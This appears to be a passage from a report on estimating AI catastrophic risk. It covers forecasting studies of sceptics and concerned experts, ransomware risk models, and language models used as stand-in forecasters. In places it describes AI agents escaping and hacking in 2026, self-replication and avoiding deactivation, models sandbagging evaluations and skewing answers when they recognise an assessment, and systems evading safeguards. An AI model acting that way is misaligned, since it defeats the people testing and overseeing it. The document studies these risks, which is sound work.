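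A common method doesn't settle which prior to use. If negotiators agreed on the event, the steps and the likelihood ratio for each test result, the two groups' odds would still differ by a factor of 208. They could write a prior into the method. Every assessor would then report the same figure, but at least one side would think it rested on the wrong prior.

Real people's priors are less fixed than the ones in the theorems. What someone calls a prior may come from years of reading and experience that they have never spelled out. If people who disagree spelled these out, they might find that they have evidence to exchange. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

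### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first large test of this question, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, some experts on a particular danger and the others superforecasters, forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

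The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, which includes disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about other dangers, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

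Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, where nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

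That explanation may be right, but lasting disagreement is weak evidence for it. Bayesians with different priors would also have kept disagreeing if they had little new evidence to share. Some readers of the results suggested simpler explanations, such as dwindling participation or too few experts who knew much about machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them.

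### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute designed its next study partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral moderators to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, they also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%.

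Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe, which meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or an annual world economy of less than $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each summarised the other's views. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

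| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167. The ratio of the highest to the lowest forecast fell much further, from 650 million to 550,000, but mainly because the lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million. One of the sceptics' revisions only corrected a typing error, which shows how unreliable a spread based on single extreme answers is.

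The discussions caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. A fourth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI taking power without causing one. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting the typing error.

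Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In a closing survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own. Difficulty imagining human extinction explains only part of it. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians still differed by a factor of 32, at 1% and 32%.

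A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of the four most developed questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes answer and the chance of a catastrophe given that answer.

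Of the questions participants forecast, the best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would bring together each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle, under the code names Blake and Yael, gave these figures:

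| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two estimates of a yes gives about 22%, so the gap they can expect once they know the answer is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

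That is about 5% smaller than today's gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, get 5.35%.) The narrowing comes entirely from the case where the answer is no and Yael becomes slightly less worried. A yes would widen the gap in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The likelihood ratio for a yes is about 1.5 to 1 for Yael and 1.1 to 1 for Blake, far below the 100 to 1 in the first table.

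The 5% depends on what the participants themselves expect, so it doesn't prove that evidence can't bring the groups together. Nobody who reasons consistently can expect to be persuaded. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, since otherwise their estimate should already be higher. So people who are confident in opposite directions will always predict that little will change, though events may change their minds more than they expect.

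The median sceptic gave a yes on the METR question only a 1% chance, but a yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant thought a yes far more likely and would stay at 25%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would therefore fall from 250 to 25. This is good evidence for the narrowing view, because the sceptics named in advance a finding that would greatly change their estimate.

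On other questions, the participants disagreed about what the evidence would mean. One was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI powerful enough to produce the growth would be dangerous, while others reasoned that the growth would mean people had learned to control the AI.

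The answers could also change with a little more thought. In one question's scenario, AI systems kill people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question, the median estimate of catastrophe risk in that case was 37%. After about an hour's work on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

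The most informative question for each group, among those that events would settle by 2030, was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. If two governments each trust only their own experts, a joint panel could reach a conclusion that persuades neither.

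### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
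| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The figures are medians, so the periods do not add up exactly to the total.)

The estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 over the whole thousand years and by a factor of 4.6 before 2100. For AI systems deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the medians are 0.02% and 12%, a factor of 600. The same people gave all of these answers, so changing the event and deadline can reduce the gap from a factor of 600 to 1.3 without anyone changing their mind.

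Negotiators could get both sides to accept a figure by defining the event broadly and choosing a long period, but that figure would be of little use for deciding whether to allow a system next year. The sceptics place most of the danger after 2100, so they could accept an estimate of the risk over a thousand years and still see no urgency.

The concerned participants and the sceptics differ mainly over speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks could take a very long time to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might develop powerful AI without using it widely.

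### Different ideas of good evidence

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many other species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

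One participant described the same split as a difference in default assumptions. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities to get a small chance of extinction, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival. Adopting either list as the common method would therefore favour one side before anyone had entered a probability.

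This disagreement is more fundamental than the clashes over causes and forecasts that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests. Two people who disagree about a cause can look for a test of it, but these groups disagreed about which kinds of argument and evidence deserve weight. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants kept disagreeing because they began with different priors and got little new evidence from talking to each other, and Bayes's rule predicts roughly that result under those conditions.

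### What the two studies leave untested

People who think a shared method narrows disagreement can fairly object that neither study tested one. The organisers asked participants to argue and forecast, but did not give them a common model to fill in. If the participants had followed the same steps and agreed on how much weight to give each kind of evidence, they might have resolved more of their disagreements.

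The objection has limits, because the 2023 study already had several parts of a common method. All 22 people used the same event, deadline and forecasting procedure, so different readings of the question can't account for much of the 167-fold difference that remained. The study lacked an agreed model for estimating the risk. Carlsmith's reviewers had one, and their estimates still differed by a factor of millions, but nobody recorded what they thought before they saw it. A proper test would record everyone's estimates first, give the common model to a random half of the participants, and compare how far each half's estimates moved.

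The participants also exchanged arguments without producing new data. In most adversarial collaborations, the opponents run a study together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. About 34% said that views had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Researchers rarely gave up their original theory, but many gained a better idea of when each side was right. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

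Arguments alone can move people who are new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

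Before the event, people's estimates were not clearly related to how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates, so hearing the same arguments had created a difference between the groups. The audience had chosen to attend, only one speaker made the case, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. Still, government-appointed assessors would have more in common with the experts than with the newcomers.

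### How the early forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

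| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, because fast progress in language models would raise all four, so the true combined ratio may be closer to the ratio for a single result.

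The experts did worse on climate technology. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide the world would remove from the air, but the experts were more optimistic. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

The institute then found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A government therefore can't use these results to decide whose estimate to trust. Better forecasts of AI progress also don't bear directly on the main dispute. In the 2023 study, both sceptics and concerned participants expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would be dangerous and how people would respond.

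More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects experts' predictions. Such surveys could show whether experts converge as new evidence arrives, which a tournament lasting a few months could hardly do.

### The cruxes and the incidents of 2026

The escapes of AI agents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, were the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for. They don't settle the METR question by themselves. Breaking into another company's computers is one way to acquire resources, but the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can acquire resources, avoid deactivation and devise ways to copy themselves.

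The attack fits another of the 2023 questions more closely. Participants had forecast whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after the system showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative and getting around a developer's attempts to restrict it. Whether the answer is now yes depends partly on whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system.

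Even a clear yes would leave the groups far apart. In that case, the median sceptic expected to go from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 30%. The ratio between their estimates would fall from 250 to 150. Their actual reactions may be stronger or weaker, since people are not necessarily good at predicting how they will respond to news.

The wording of the METR question could also cause disagreement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the question's criteria is much harder to meet than the others for the most advanced models, which need specialised hardware. The reader wrote that, by human standards, meeting it would take a team of engineers. If an evaluator reports in 2030 that models have passed an easier version, the concerned group could count that as a yes and the sceptics as a no, unless they have agreed beforehand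 on exactly what the models must do.

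## Whether the inputs for AI risk can be tied to measurements

Even if the sceptics and the concerned group agreed on what a model must do to pass a test, they would still need a way to turn the result into a probability of harm. Researchers have made the most progress on this for cyberattacks, where records of past attacks supply some of the inputs and developers routinely test how well their models can hack. A common method should narrow the range of estimates when people can measure the inputs but, according to the relocation view, not when they have to guess them.

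### Estimating the damage from ransomware

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, which gives hundreds of possibilities. After removing unrealistic and near-identical combinations, the researchers kept nine, from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. In the second step, they break each scenario into four factors:

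expected annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.

The third step is a baseline, which is the damage to expect if attackers get no useful help from AI. One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. From threat reports, surveys and case studies, the researchers estimated that getting in works 60% of the time, running malicious code 50%, gaining wider privileges 70%, moving through the network 65% and encrypting the data 80%. With four further steps, the chance that a whole attack succeeds is 6.4%. They assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year:

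10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The table shows the range they considered credible for some of the inputs.

| Input | Best estimate | Credible range | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through the network | 65% | 50% to 80% | 1.6 |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 75% to 95% | 1.3 |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 60% to 90% | 1.5 |
| Victim pays | 30% | 15% to 50% | 3.3 |
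| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | 5 |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | 8 |

The technical steps have narrow ranges, partly because an estimate of 80% can be at most 20 percentage points too low. The sums of money are less certain, and the sources conflict. Two firms found that about 30% of victims pay, while a third firm's survey implied at least 56%, possibly because it asked companies about their worst attack.

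Some of these conflicts hardly affect the result. Murray and colleagues took a reported average ransom of $106,000 to be a median and estimated a mean about five times higher. If $106,000 was the mean, the damage per attack would fall by only 16%, because most of the damage is the cost of recovery. The ransom is added to the other costs, so an error in it changes the result less than the same proportional error would in a chain of multiplied probabilities.

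They could also check their inputs against a known total. The inputs imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they think do this kind of work, that comes to about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide totaled $813 million in 2024. An assessor whose inputs implied $60 billion would have to revise at least one of them, whatever their prior.

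Reviewers with relevant experience can also catch bad inputs. Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, and it's hard to imagine a similar test for the probability that AI systems would try to take lasting control, because nobody knows which figure would be false.

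### Adding the effect of AI

The fourth step is to choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what AI can do. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix flaws in real software. They ranked the tasks in each from easiest to hardest.

Nobody has data that link a benchmark score directly to the success of real attacks, so in the fifth step experts estimate the link. They consider an AI model that can reliably solve a given task and every easier one, and estimate what each input would be if criminals had full access to that model. For each input, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their reasons in a workshop, and answer again. Nine experts did this for the ransomware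 scenario, which had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per round.

In the last step, a computer fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities, this is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a related curve whose mean depends on its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

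mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of groups is 10, but allows for as few as 5 or as many as 60. The mean is then 17.5, well above the expert's best guess.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' curves by repeating a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of annual damage that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

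Using one expert's answers at a time preserves the connection between that person's answers, which Bates's random draws lost. If one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 90% each, multiplying each expert's own answers and averaging the results gives 41%, compared with an average of 25% when the answers are mixed at random.

### What nine experts disagreed about

The experts shared the same structure, baseline and list of test tasks, so most of their differences had to come from how much they thought AI would change each input. The table summarises their discussion.

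| Input | Reason to expect a large effect | Reason to expect a small effect | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could start with old, published ransomware code | They would still need a reputation and contacts | Large, and larger for more capable AI |
| Getting in | The hardest test tasks involve flaws that let attackers in | The easier tasks hardly help | Little about the easier tasks |
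| Gaining privileges | AI could work faster, before anyone notices | The victim's security settings matter more | Wide for more capable AI |
| Moving through the network | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms | Large |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more damaging data and write better threats | Company policy decides, and victims can hire negotiators | Among the largest for any probability |
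| Recovery cost | Deeper intrusions cost more to repair | Attackers with high-level access already reach most systems | Large, and larger for more capable AI |

Murray and colleagues report that experts' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers can. The variation in quantities also grew with the difficulty of the test task, so the experts disagreed most about AI systems more capable than any they had seen, the systems that a limit on catastrophic risk would mainly need to cover.

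The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Better instructions might have removed some of this disagreement.

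The models estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained most of the increase in every scenario, and none explained most of the uncertainty, so resolving one input would still leave the total uncertain. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

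### A network that includes the defenders

AI companies have set their own limits for cyber risk, but these are hard to compare. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of breaking critical infrastructure, while Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many of these limits rest only on tests of ability or on narrow scenarios. They propose using Bayesian networks to estimate when a risk becomes intolerable, with phishing as the example.

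Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but each of their models follows an attack from start to finish and includes little about how defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues model the wider system, with defences as separate variables.

A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Assessor A thinks there is a 40% chance that a new AI model can write highly persuasive personal emails, and that half of companies have strong email filters. A also estimates the chance that a phishing campaign gets an employee's password in each case:

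| | Weak filters | Strong filters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is highly persuasive | 20% | 5% |
| AI is not | 8% | 2% |

Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 8%. If a test then shows that the AI is highly persuasive, only the first row applies and the estimate rises to 12.5%. If every company also installed strong filters, the estimate would fall to 5%. Regulators can therefore compare how much a safeguard and a change in the AI each affect the risk.

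Assessor B agrees with A on everything except the first row, where B's figures are half of A's. B's overall estimate is 5.5% before the test and 6.25% after it. A's estimate was 1.5 times B's before the test and is twice B's after it, although both accepted the same measurement. The test settled what the AI could do, so their disagreement about the consequences now has a larger effect on their estimates.

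Networks also need many inputs. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

### From test results to inputs

A benchmark result can show that an ability exists, but it is poor evidence of how often people would use it or how much harm they would do. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues describes this as a gap between what tests measure and what risk models need. For example, Murray and colleagues had no test of ransom negotiation. They tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they acknowledge that the two may be unrelated.

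Even a relevant score takes judgement to interpret. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had, a system found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. It missed many easier ones, so its ability didn't correspond to any one place in the ranking. The researchers added the five ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different cut-off and got different inputs from the same score.

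Models usually treat inputs as independent. This assumption is hard to drop because the number of pairs that could be linked grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. The ransomware model uses the chance of each step given the one before it, which captures some of the dependence, but it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success. More criminals would presumably join in if attacks worked more often. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 groups each succeed 5% of the time or that 30 groups each succeed 15% of the time. The average number of successes is 2.5 per round of attacks, but multiplying the average number of groups (20) by the average success rate (10%) gives 2.

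If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every input estimated from their tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that a risk model that included this possibility would depend on it more than on anything else.

The usual way to find such errors is to compare predictions with outcomes, as insurers do with floods. The workshop participants had no outcomes to compare against, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Researchers can check whether a result is stable when an input changes, but a stable result can still be wrong.

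Predictions about ordinary cybercrime should be easier to check. One of the ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect that security firms could detect such a rise. But its cause would be hard to identify, because AI and defences will both keep changing in the meantime. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

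Experts fill all these gaps with their own judgement. According to the workshop report, reliance on expert judgement is growing partly because tests are weak, and too much of it shifts the uncertainty onto subjective opinion.

### Measuring an input directly

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

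The trial is much better evidence about that input than a quiz score, but it does not show that AI has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 76 people had succeeded without AI and 10 of 77 with it. The success rate would have nearly doubled, but chance could easily produce that difference. Two assessors could therefore accept the trial's results and still put different figures in their models.

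The result also comes from AI systems that developers have since replaced. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over trials partly because trials are expensive and each applies to particular models. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half in autumn 2025. A government relying on the mid-2025 trial's result in December 2026 would have to guess how much the effect had grown.

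Two assessors can also read the same company's evidence differently. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. METR and Anthropic disagreed even though the speed of progress is much easier to measure than the chance of a takeover and Anthropic had the most complete data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a separate assessment of the acceleration, so other governments' experts could not easily tell who was right.

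### How much weaker the data are for loss of control

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it could also work for loss of control. The table compares what an assessor could start from for each risk.

| What the method needs | Ransomware | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A list of steps | A widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics | No agreed equivalent |
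| A baseline without AI | Years of incident reports and payment records | None, because the danger comes from AI itself |
| A check on the total | Ransom payments worldwide | No past cases to count |
| Evidence of AI's effect | Hacking tests, plus expert judgement | Tests of ability, which don't settle whether a system would seek control |
| Reliable tests | Criminals use the AI as a tool | The system under test may try to evade safeguards |

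Assessors A and B give estimates of the risk of a permanent loss of control that differ by a factor of 213. Measurement could probably settle their disagreement about the first two steps, which are whether developers build capable systems and how much freedom organisations give them. That would reduce the difference to a factor of about 95. If realistic trials also settled whether safeguards hold, it would fall to a factor of 13.5. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI systems would try to take lasting control and whether the loss would be permanent, and there is no record or direct test for either question.

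Better data on cybercrime may not help much in estimating the risk of cyber catastrophes either. A successful attack in the ransomware model costs about $0.8 million, while California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and that analysts should model these separately. Two of their scenarios involve sabotaging the electricity grid, but they had no human estimates of AI's effect in those scenarios and used estimates from language models instead.

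### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people know both AI and a particular danger well. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine. Estimating one scenario can also take weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked it to answer as each one.

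In the ransomware scenario, estimates from people could be compared with those from the language model standing in for them. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attacks each makes and the damage per attack are all 70% lower, total damage is about 1/37 as large. The actual totals differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases, although the people and the model used the same structure, baseline and benchmarks.

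The five imaginary experts' answers varied less than the people's did. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, even though the instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could. The researchers suspect that the imaginary experts were too similar to provide a real range of opinion.

Kauk found that the 241 models' answers to the researcher survey's question on extinction or disempowerment were similarly close together. Their median was 10.0%, and their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0 points.

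Agreement among 241 estimators would be strong evidence if each had reached its answer separately, because their individual errors would mostly cancel out. Errors that they share don't cancel. If r is the correlation between any two estimators' errors, n estimators are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The 241 models are equivalent to about ten independent opinions if the correlation is 0.1, and to two if it is 0.5. Nobody can calculate the real correlation without knowing the true risk, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. The models share training data, developers may shape their answers in similar ways, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Counting the models' answers alongside the researchers' would partly count the researchers twice.

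Kauk also considered whether the models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely with one another. Both patterns would fit estimates that increasingly reflect the models' own abilities, but newer models may agree more simply because they share more training data.

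Governments could make their estimates agree by taking the inputs from language models. Even if each used models from its own country, the results would be close. After adjusting for differences such as price and release date, Kauk found that the odds given by Chinese models were 1.25 times those given by American ones, enough to raise a 10% estimate to about 12%. But a government whose own experts put the risk at 0.1% would have little reason to accept either figure.

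The workshop report adds that language models would be assessing the danger of systems like themselves, and that more capable ones might recognise an assessment and skew their answers. Kauk suggests testing how much of the agreement comes from copying by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether it still gives an estimate of 10%.
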